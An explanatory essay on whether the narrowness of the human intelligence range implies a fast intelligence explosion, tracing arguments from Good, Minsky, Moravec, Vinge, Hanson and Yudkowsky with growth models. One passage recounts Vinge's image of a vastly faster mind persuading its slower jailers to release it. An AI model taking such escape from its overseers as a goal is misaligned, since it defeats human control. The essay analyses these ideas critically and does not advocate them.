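# How wide is the human range of intelligence, and does it matter for an intelligence explosion?

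## What it means to call a mind a few times smarter than a human

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they far exceed human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. The "self" is a little misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that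 the loop can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, without any one program rewriting its own code.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe its length. An intelligence explosion is a feedback mechanism that could drive a takeoff, but a takeoff could in principle happen without feedback if human engineers just kept building better machines. Popular accounts tend to blur the two ideas. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for one event.

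Where there is feedback, the length of the takeoff depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round lasts. In a common model, the AI's ability A grows at a rate of kA^r, where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if r is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Ord objects that real rounds take time. Training a new AI model can take months, and unless that time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, ability can grow faster and faster without ever becoming infinite.

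None of this means much until we decide what A measures. Many people who argue about takeoff have used a simpler yardstick, the human range, which is the span of ability from the least to the most capable people, on one task or in general. They argue that if the range is narrow, a machine as capable as an ordinary person is close to passing everyone. A few-times-human mind would lie somewhat beyond the top of the range, with ability a small multiple of a human's on some stated measure, but such a measure is hard to find.

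### Two runners and a robot

Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon on April 26, 2026, in 1:59:30, the first marathon under two hours (Connor, *Sawe smashes 2-hour mark setting record at London Marathon*, 2026). Around 60% of the field uploaded their data to the running app Strava, and the median time among the men who did so was 3:59:06 (runABC, *TCS London Marathon reflections for 2026*, 2026). The performance distance between Sawe and the median man, meaning how far apart their results are, is therefore almost exactly a factor of two.

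Their design distance, or how differently they are built, is tiny. Both have the same arrangement of bones and muscles, and the same kind of heart and lungs. They differ somewhat in proportions and physiology, and a great deal in training, but they are far more like each other than like an ostrich or a bicycle. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, also uses runners as an example, noting that their bodies have nearly identical designs but the worst are still nowhere near as good as the best. So a small design distance doesn't prove that the performance distance is small.

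Development effort is the time, research and computing it takes to move a machine from one level of ability to another. Running is an example here too. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2025, and the winner finished in 2:40:42. That robot ran more slowly than the median man in London did over twice the distance. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50:26, well under the human record of 57:20, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). Engineers had taken decades to get a two-legged machine to run at all, but the winning robots went from slower than the median man to faster than the human record in a year.

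Nobody could have inferred the year it took from the other two quantities, the twofold gap between Sawe and the median man and the similarity of their bodies, because the engineers were working with motors and batteries and did not need to reproduce whatever makes one person faster than another. Running is different from thinking, and one race cannot settle how quickly AI will cross the human range in anything else. But much of the dispute over superhuman AI consists of attempts to infer one of these three quantities from another. Most often, people argue from the similarity of human brains that a machine will need little extra work to go from ordinary to brilliant.

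### IQ is a finishing position

IQ is much closer to a runner's finishing place than to their finishing time. We can say that one runner is twice as fast as another because we time them. If we knew only the order in which they finished, we couldn't work out how many times faster one was, since the runner who comes 200th is not a hundred times slower than the one who comes second.

IQ was originally a ratio. Early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200. That score meant the child performed like someone twice as old, which is different from having twice the ability. The method also did not work for adults, because a forty-year-old cannot sensibly have a mental age of eighty. Makers of modern tests instead give the questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and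 map the ranks onto a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A modern IQ score therefore gives a person's place among people of about the same age.

The psychologist Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ with inches, liters and grams, which are ratio scales, where zero means none of the thing and 100 units are twice 50. IQ has no such zero, so someone with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% or so of the population but is not 30% smarter than someone at 100. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* puts IQ on an ordinal scale at best, which means that ten points near the middle may not be the same difference in ability as ten points near the top. Haier calls it an interval scale, but still warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136.

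A high IQ score indicates how rare the score is. To calculate the rarity, we subtract 100 from the score, divide by 15 to get the number of standard deviations above the mean, and look up the share of a normal distribution beyond that point. An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) / 15, or 6.67, standard deviations above the mean, and the share beyond it is about 1.3 in 100 billion.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
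|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

An IQ of 200 is a one-in-76-billion result, so we would expect a single case in about nine times the world's present population. "Three times as intelligent", naively taken to mean an IQ of 300, is roughly a one-in-10^40 result. These figures are calculated by assuming that the bell curve holds that far out. Nobody has checked this, because most tests stop at about 160 and test makers' samples run to a few thousand people.

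Even if the curve does hold, knowing how rare a person's ability is doesn't establish how many times smarter than average they are. If men's heights average 175 centimeters with a standard deviation of 7, and follow the curve exactly, then a man as rare as an IQ of 200 is about 222 centimeters tall, or 27% above average. The richest person alive is less rare, at one in about eight billion, but owns more than a million times what the average person does. We can't tell from IQ scores whether ability varies more like height or more like wealth. If a machine beat every person on the test, we would know that it ranked above them, but not by how much.

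Ord thinks the difficulty goes beyond IQ. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Some mean the ability to do many things, while others, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, mean how efficiently a system learns new ones. Even if they agreed perfectly on how to rank systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of the odds of winning, so progress that looks steady in rating points looks exponential in odds.

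### Multiples that do mean something

Some quantities that matter for an intelligence explosion have a true zero, so it makes sense to compare them using multiples. Speed is one of them. If a program takes one hour to do work that takes a skilled person ten, it is ten times as fast at that work, whatever the unit of time. (Haier reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted to measure people by their response times in milliseconds for this reason.) Multiples also make sense for the number of copies of a program and for its output, as long as someone can count that output in problems solved or working code delivered.

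The multiples could be very large. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves, and pool their experience, even without any improvement in the quality of their thinking. But more speed can't always make up for a lack of quality. A person who could not follow a certain proof in a lifetime of trying would still not follow it if they could do a lifetime's thinking in a week.

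Multiplying the amount of AI labor also need not multiply research progress by the same factor. In some of the economic models that Ord reviews, AI labor equals the available computing power times the efficiency with which the AI uses it, so doubling either one doubles the labor. Research progress then depends on labor raised to a power, usually less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If that power were one half, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make progress ten times as fast. Ord remarks that such models strictly describe a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successor smarter.

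The one serious recent attempt to put the quality of thinking itself on a ratio scale is *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). It introduces 18 scales for such things as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, each with a zero for tasks that make no demand of that kind. A language model graded 16,108 test questions on these scales. Roughly one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 100,000 at level 6. A model's level on a scale gives real information about which questions it can answer. For example, a small DeepSeek model rated about 4.5 in quantitative reasoning got 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems that mostly demand level 2, and 13.3% on olympiad problems at around 4 and 5.

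Zhou and colleagues want to be able to call a level-6 question twice as demanding as a level-3 one. They can, but only in the sense that the level number doubles. With each level, people who can answer become about ten times rarer, a rule of thumb that Zhou and colleagues leave to future work to calibrate. Someone could instead measure by rarity and call the level-6 question about a thousand times as demanding. So "twice" is well defined on these scales, as it is not for IQ, but it depends on a convention in a way that "twice as fast" does not.

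### Three thresholds that pass for "human level"

Forecasts often give a date for "human-level" AI, and the phrase can refer to at least three events. A machine might match a typical person, exceed the best person, or become able to improve AI without human help, which is what an intelligence explosion requires.

An AI that matches a typical person does not by itself bring about an intelligence explosion, because a typical person cannot do AI research. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* argues that if narrow programs generally take a long while to move through the human range, general AI will need some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

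Good's definition requires a machine to exceed the best person at every intellectual activity. The argument requires less, because a machine that surpassed all human engineers at designing AI would start the loop even if it were bad at poetry and cooking. AI systems so far have been above the best people at some tasks and below ordinary people at others, so the three events may not come in the order in which they are easiest to list.

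Improving AI without human help is a matter of degree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then takes over parts of the work while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Only the last stage fits the interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion, a process that eventually sustains itself without human intervention. But their test for the AI systems doing the research was only that they can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, whereas earlier work required that an AI could replace any remote researcher at a leading company. Choosing between those two definitions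 can move a forecast by years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly suggests stating how much of the work people still do, and where. It adds that AI doing a growing share of the work is not evidence of a self-sustaining process unless the gains from one round raise the capacity to make the next.

Once these terms are separated, the dispute comes down to two questions. Is the human range small compared with what lies below and above it? And does its size tell us how fast AI will cross it? Writers have often answered both together, assuming that AI must cross a small range quickly. That may be right, but it needs its own argument, because the size of the range depends on the scale used to measure it, while the time AI takes to cross it depends on what its builders have to work with.

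## 1950s to 1993: the first arguments that superhuman machines would follow quickly

The people who first argued that machines would soon surpass humans said little about how much humans differ from one another. They were interested in what would happen afterwards, and they disagreed, mostly without noticing, about which humans a machine had to surpass.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, thought it probable that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Those advantages would help a machine whether it started out dull or clever, but Turing did not estimate how long either kind would take to surpass humans.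 In another BBC talk, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he said only that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do".

The mathematician John von Neumann had come closer to describing a mechanism in 1949, in a lecture about machines that build other machines. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Von Neumann said that machines below a critical size can only build things simpler than themselves, but that above it each can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". He was talking about complexity, which is not the same as intelligence. But his threshold is the point where a machine can build one superior to itself, and that point could lie anywhere relative to human ability.

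### Good's argument, one premise at a time

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His first version of the argument, from 1959, also set a threshold without mentioning the best human. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that once a machine is "good enough", people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The famous version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), sets a much higher bar. Spelled out, it goes like this:

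1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. So it can design machines better than itself, which design better ones still, and human intelligence ends up far behind.

Good combined the last two steps when he wrote that the machine "could design even better machines", without saying what they would be better than. There is a decent reason to think the third step leads to the fourth. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the best machine people had designed, and it would be a better designer than they are, so with similar time and resources it should be able to design a machine better than itself.

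The trouble is that the definition compares the machine with one person, "however clever", and no one person designs a computer. A machine could beat the best engineer alive and still be worse at the job than ten thousand engineers with decades of notes and a chip factory. (Good had part of an answer to this. In an earlier essay he pointed out that machines could communicate closely enough to act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech.)

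Even if one round succeeds, later gains may shrink too quickly for an explosion. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some meaningful scale, its successor adds 10, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before. Ability then never exceeds 120. If each generation instead adds 10% to whatever it inherits, the 25th successor has more than ten times the ability of the original. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but his premises don't determine which of these series we would get. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with some of the missing premises included.

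The word "far" in the definition causes a different problem, because a machine that far surpasses every person is already well beyond human intelligence before it designs anything. The argument therefore doesn't address the question that interests us here, which is how long a machine would take to get from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence. The 1959 version does cover that transition, since "good enough" might mean the level of a competent engineer, though it might not.

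### From a lizard to Newton

Good gave his view of the gap in a less famous essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. So the main problem for a builder of intelligent machines was perhaps to reach "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as the lizard-level machine. A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better" would then cost only a small percentage more.

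Good thought people would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". This would lead to explosive progress in science, far faster than any before. He guessed that it would all happen by 1978.

This is already the argument that a machine will cross the human range very quickly. Good reasons that Newton's brain is much like anyone's, so the design distance is small and crossing it should take little development effort. According to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave the talks behind his 1965 paper in October 1962 and January 1963, so the lizard and the formal definition date from about the same time.

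The strength of the inference depends on what makes the machine expensive. Good estimated the cost of his machine from its parts, starting with the 10 billion or so neurons of the human cortex. If parts are the main expense, a machine equal to Newton can't cost much more than one equal to anyone else. But the builders don't have a blueprint of an ordinary baby, let alone of Newton. If the main expense is finding the arrangement of parts that makes a Newton, we can't infer much about the cost of the search from the similarity of the finished brains. Evolution also did not work toward mathematics or machine design, so the time it took to produce each animal is weak evidence about how long an engineer would need.

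Good raised an objection to his own argument in a footnote. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might become impossible to organize, as a business or a country can grow too large, and this might be why people are not much more intelligent than they are. If so, the best humans would already be near a ceiling, and a larger machine might be no improvement. Good preferred the explanation that a bigger head would make us top-heavy, and he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. If machines did have one, he looked to specially bred human geniuses to get past it.

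### Months from average to genius

In November 1970, *Life* magazine printed what became the best-known forecast that machines would cross the human range of intelligence quickly. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself and reach "genius level" in a few months. A few months after that, its powers would be "incalculable".

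Historians of AI report that Minsky later complained of being misquoted. Darrach was certainly careless. His article calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot it is about (Shakey), and claims that this robot proves machines can think. The forecast is therefore better evidence of what a magazine reader in 1970 could learn about AI than of what Minsky believed. Darrach did check the prediction with other researchers. Many of them thought the dates too hopeful and asked for 15 years, but he doesn't report that any of them objected to the prediction that superhuman machines would follow within months.

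Taken at face value, the forecast starts much lower than Good's. The machine only has to match an average person, and it gets to genius by studying, with no mention of redesign. But an average person who studies for decades usually learns a great deal without becoming a genius, so the machine would need more than study. Elsewhere in the article, researchers at Minsky's laboratory describe a process more like Good's, in which a computer designs and builds one "vastly more complex and intelligent than itself", and so on indefinitely.

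Both dates passed without any such machine. Shakey understood about 100 words of written English and could not learn from a book. This is a reason to doubt Good and Minsky's judgment of how hard it was to reach the human range. It isn't evidence about how long a machine would take to cross that range, because no machine had reached it by 1978.

### One rung for all of humanity

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, thought progress had disappointed because AI researchers were using computers about a million times too weak. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he made the case by measuring nervous systems and computers in the same units. A 1978 revision, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, plots both on one chart.

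He assumed that a human nervous system contains about 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off about a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The same calculation gives about a billion for a bee, which has a million neurons. The PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, processed less than 10 million, which put it between a slug and a bee. Chimpanzees are just below humans on the chart, and sperm whales are just above.

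All humans share one point on the chart because its scale is logarithmic, with each mark standing for ten times the computing power of the one below, and human brains differ too little in size for the differences to show. We can turn the chart into a timetable with Moravec's figure for the price of an electronic switch, which had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, the computing power that a fixed sum buys would take about 23 years to go from a bee's to a person's, and under two and a half years to go from a chimpanzee's to a person's. The timetable would have no gap between an average person and a genius, since the chart puts them at the same point.

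But the chart measures only hardware, and hardware does not track achievement very well even in Moravec's own account of animals:

| Animal | Brain size compared with a human's | What Moravec credits it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | One third | Learning to use tools and some sign language |
| Gorilla | One half | The same |
| Some dolphins | About equal | Grasping and communicating complex ideas |
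| Elephant | About 5 times | Learning 500 commands, remembering for decades |
| Killer whale | 7 times | Planning better than dolphins |

None of these animals has built even a simple boat. Moravec accepted that people might not be the most intelligent animals individually, and credited our position to culture, which lets us exchange ideas on a huge scale. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagrees with him on most points, and says that modern humans probably are the most intelligent animals individually. It also expresses doubt that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and suggests that existing computers might reach that level if programmed well enough. If that is right, a machine's position on the ladder is a poor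 guide to what it can do.

Moravec later had to account for differences between people when he updated the ladder after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. By then he rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and Deep Blue at about 3 million. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained the near tie by supposing that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. A beginner has about the same brainpower but plays terribly, so a beginner's efficiency must be far lower. This explanation attributes the whole difference between Kasparov and a beginner to efficiency, which the ladder doesn't measure.

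Moravec's estimates of computing power are also rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls raising his estimate for the human brain from 10 trillion operations per second to 100 trillion between one book and the next, because he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. That tenfold increase is larger than the gap between a chimpanzee and a person on the same scale.

### Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind

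Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, drew on both Good and Moravec in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which our models of the future stop working.

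Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it, or a large computer network might, together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. If he was right, the first superhuman mind would start from the top of the human range and might be only a little above it.

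He wrote that if a machine can equal a human, there is "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent ones shortly afterward. He gave no argument for this, though he returned to it in 1998 when replying to critics. He did expect some warning, because automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Machines would therefore spend years moving through the human range, task by task, before the sudden change began.

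Vinge's most useful contribution was to distinguish two meanings of "superhuman". Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, while strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind. To show why the difference matters, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would arrive at anything a human would call an insight. Presumably it wouldn't. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

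The weak kind can still be formidable if the multiple is large enough. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner gets about 19,000 years of thinking for each week of theirs, and will surely find a way to talk them into letting him out. If he thought only three times as fast, he would get three weeks. That would help, but real prisoners already have more time to think than their guards, and most don't escape. Vinge's other example is a servant with a thousand times our capabilities. He never considers a mind only a few times as fast or as capable as a person.

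The dog example is less decisive than it looks. Dogs make no progress over a thousand years because each one starts again from almost the same place, while humans have made a great deal by writing things down and teaching each other. A fast human mind might therefore keep making progress where a fast dog would not. The example bears on our own limits only if there is a further kind of mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. Vinge thought there was, and suggested that strongly superhuman minds would communicate much faster than speech allows, and copy and merge parts of themselves. But the thought experiment assumes that such minds are possible and can't show that they are.

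### What the rise of humans can tell us about the threshold

Vinge thought the best comparison was with evolution. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can ask "what if?" in their heads, and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one that separates us from the lower animals.

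The best reason to think a machine just above the best human could bring that about is the chimpanzee. Its brain is a third the size of ours, a difference of about half a mark on Moravec's chart, yet people decide whether chimpanzees have forests to live in. If tripling brain size made that difference once, tripling it again might make a similar one, and a mind a few times the human level would matter as much as the first humans did.

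Elephants are a counterexample, because their brains are five times the size of ours. What sets humans apart is most likely language and culture, which elephants lack and which let one person's discovery outlive them. A machine somewhat more intelligent than Einstein wouldn't automatically gain anything comparably new. The abilities Vinge lists for strongly superhuman minds, such as copying and merging, might well be comparably new, but a machine could have them with only ordinary intelligence. In that case, the threshold has no particular connection to the top of the human range.

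Nothing of the kind happens within the human range either. Newton was far better at mathematics than most people, and his work changed the world over the following centuries by ordinary means, through books and students. The gap between him and his neighbors was not comparable to the gap between them and chimpanzees. It would be a coincidence if a threshold that large came just above the most capable human. It is still possible, just as water at 90°C shows little sign that it will boil at 100°C.

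The rise of humans was also slow by human standards. Our species lived for roughly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so the first people past the threshold would not have noticed an explosion. A machine might get through the equivalent of those years very quickly, but then the explosion would be due in large part to its speed, and Vinge's comparison involves speedups of thousands of times.

So the comparison supports a threshold far above the best human, or one that depends on a new kind of ability, but gives little support to a threshold just above the best human. Vinge's essay contains a small piece of evidence against this nearer threshold. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. By that measure, many people at universities in 1993 were already superhuman when they used a computer, but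 no intelligence explosion had begun.

Vinge's case for a runaway that starts just above human level depends on Good's loop, and he quotes Good's paragraph on it. The loop works only if each round of improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Vinge also described how the runaway could fail to happen. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 were as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If so, he wrote, the growth of computing power might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and people would have some very powerful machines that never "wake up".

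## 1996 to 1998: the debate over whether human-level AI leads at once to superhuman AI

Members of the Extropians mailing list hoped to use technology to escape human limits, including aging and the limits of the brain. Many had read Vinge's essay, and from 1996 to 1998 they argued about the step it covered most briefly, from a machine that equals a person to one that far exceeds everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17 when the argument began, thought this step would take a few years at most. Robin Hanson, then a social scientist at Caltech and later an economist, doubted it would be so fast. On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, so these are not his present views, but other people still use the arguments.

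### Infinity in four years

Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on November 18, 1996. In it he defined smartness as the measure of what you find obvious, what you find obvious in retrospect, what you can comprehend, and what you can invent. He reposted the definition two weeks later. Someone who learns calculus at school can comprehend it, and after a while it may seem obvious, but few people could have invented it. Yudkowsky compared the gap between comprehending and inventing to the one between P and NP in computer science, which is roughly the gap between finding a solution and checking one.

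The definition doesn't quantify intelligence, so we can't use it to work out what a mind twice as smart would be like. It does suggest that the width of the human range depends on which ability is measured. People differ enormously in what they could invent, but rather less in what they can understand with a good teacher.

The essay's best-known argument is about speed, so it doesn't use the definition. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening lines, in which computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every "two subjective years of work". A subjective year is a year of thinking as the thinker experiences it, so a researcher running at double speed gets two per calendar year.

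Suppose that AI researchers equal to human ones take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast, and their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

At the end of the fourth year, computing speed is infinite. (The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.) The series becomes impractical before then. Its tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and its twentieth takes two minutes, and somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

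Hanson had objected to this reasoning before the essay appeared. He wrote that whether smarter beings improve themselves faster depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence, and that it might grow so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each step. On November 16, Yudkowsky (1996) replied with the four-year series and added that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in difficulty. (Moore's law is the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years.) The next day, Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that smartness doubles every two subjective years.

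Hanson was right that increasing difficulty can keep the series from converging. He gave no formula, but as an illustration, suppose each doubling needs d times as much research effort as the one before. Counting from 0, doubling n then takes 2dⁿ subjective years. The researchers are working 2ⁿ times as fast by then, so it takes 2(d/2)ⁿ calendar years. The total time is finite only if d is less than 2, in which case it is 4/(2 − d) years.

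| d | Years for the first four doublings | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit; steady doubling |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | No limit; each doubling slower |

At d = 3, progress slows down even though the researchers never stop getting faster. Forethought's recent *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines the same condition for software. It considers whether the returns to software research are greater than one, which amounts to whether d is less than 2.

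Human equivalence only sets the date when this series begins. In the formula, d doesn't change when a machine passes an ordinary person or a genius, so the width of the human range has no effect on the series.

### What Moore's law could tell them about difficulty

Hanson returned to the series in 1998, in a post to the list that is one of 15 collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times for computer hardware. He also did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. He asked whether anyone had figures on how many people had worked on hardware over the previous half century.

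More researchers and no faster progress would mean that d is above 1, but it could still be well below 2. Suppose the workforce doubles every ten years while chips keep doubling every two. The effort per doubling then grows twofold over five doublings, so d is about 1.15. The series still reaches infinity, but after 4.7 years instead of 4.

Damien Sullivan, another list member, had a more damaging objection. Yudkowsky had described Moore's law as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", but engineers design each chip with the help of computers that use the previous one. If every doubling of computer speed also doubled what an engineer could get done, steady two-year doublings would mean that the work got twice as hard each time, and d would be at least 2. Sullivan expected machines to take over more of the work eventually, but he saw no reason why the result should be explosive when the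 existing loop had been only exponential.

The strength of this argument depends on how much engineers gain from faster computers. Yudkowsky later guessed, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), that giving engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten an 18-month doubling time to about 17 months. If he was right, faster computers never did much to speed up the design of the next ones, and d could be well below 2.

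Yudkowsky stopped defending the series as a forecast when Hanson pressed him. He wrote that it was an introduction to positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation", because nobody could justify extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He also maintained that once machines do the research, we can no longer use the historical record of human progress to predict how fast progress will be. That is true, and it removes a reason to expect steady progress, but it isn't evidence that an explosion will happen.

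### Humans have not raised their own intelligence

Hanson wanted a more focused debate, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, but Good, Minsky and Moravec, who were also invited, did not. Vinge replied to each commentator, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, made the objection that bears most directly on the human range. He had no doubt that people would build human-level AI some day, and he thought weak superhumanity would probably follow easily, since engineers could speed the machine up. But he doubted that a better kind of mind would come soon afterward. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence to study in humans and had not managed to raise it, and he saw no reason why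 an AI at the same level should do better.

More did not think speed was a sufficient answer. One fast AI can do a lot of thinking, but so can a community of people who divide the work, and a fast mind still has to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought that millions of such minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden break, and that large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or centuries.

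The comparison has two weaknesses. An AI could change part of a copy of itself, run the copy, and restore the original if the change went badly, which cognitive scientists can't do with a brain. And whoever builds a human-level AI will presumably have learned something about how to build minds, which the cognitive scientists of 1998 had not. More's objection still mostly holds if the first human-level AI is a scanned copy of a human brain that nobody understands, because the copy would start out knowing as little about its own workings as we know about ours.

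### The human level as a universal bottleneck

Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered it in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long web page he announced on September 7. His answer begins by strengthening the objection. All humans, he wrote, operate "at pretty much the same level of intelligence". That could be an accident, or it could mark a universal bottleneck where minds of any kind get stuck. If so, we should expect AIs to stop there too.

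He had himself given a reason to believe in such a bottleneck. In another 1996 essay, he proposed what he called Algernon's Law, which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple change made people smarter without an offsetting disadvantage, it would probably have evolved already.

Good had argued that because human brains are so similar, a machine would pass quickly from an ordinary baby's level to Newton's. Yudkowsky took the same similarity as a reason to expect a machine to stall. Since the similarity fits both forecasts so easily, it can't be strong evidence for either unless we know what causes it.

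Yudkowsky argues in his rebuttal that people don't design their own brains. Genes set up the architecture, and growth and learning wire it automatically, far below the level of conscious thought. Minds with human intelligence have therefore never had the chance to improve themselves, so the fact that people all end up near the same level doesn't show that they tried and failed.

This seems right, but it also counts against Good's inference. If people are similar in intelligence because they belong to one species, just as runners are similar in speed, then we can't infer from that similarity where machines will stall or how quickly they will cross the human range.

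Yudkowsky went further and claimed that human intelligence is easy to raise. He thought that giving a mental ability more neurons would be enough, and that only the energy neurons use had kept evolution from adding more. He put the brain's share of the body's energy at about 20%. He offered little support for his claim, describing his evidence as something he had personally witnessed and would find hard to prove.

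### Why a human-equivalent AI might not be human-level

In the second half of the reply, Yudkowsky said that an AI with every human ability would also have the abilities of a computer, and he thought the combination would be far past human from the first day. He imagined Kasparov and Deep Blue as a single mind that could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, blink out for a fraction of a second while it went through a million moves, and come back with the answer.

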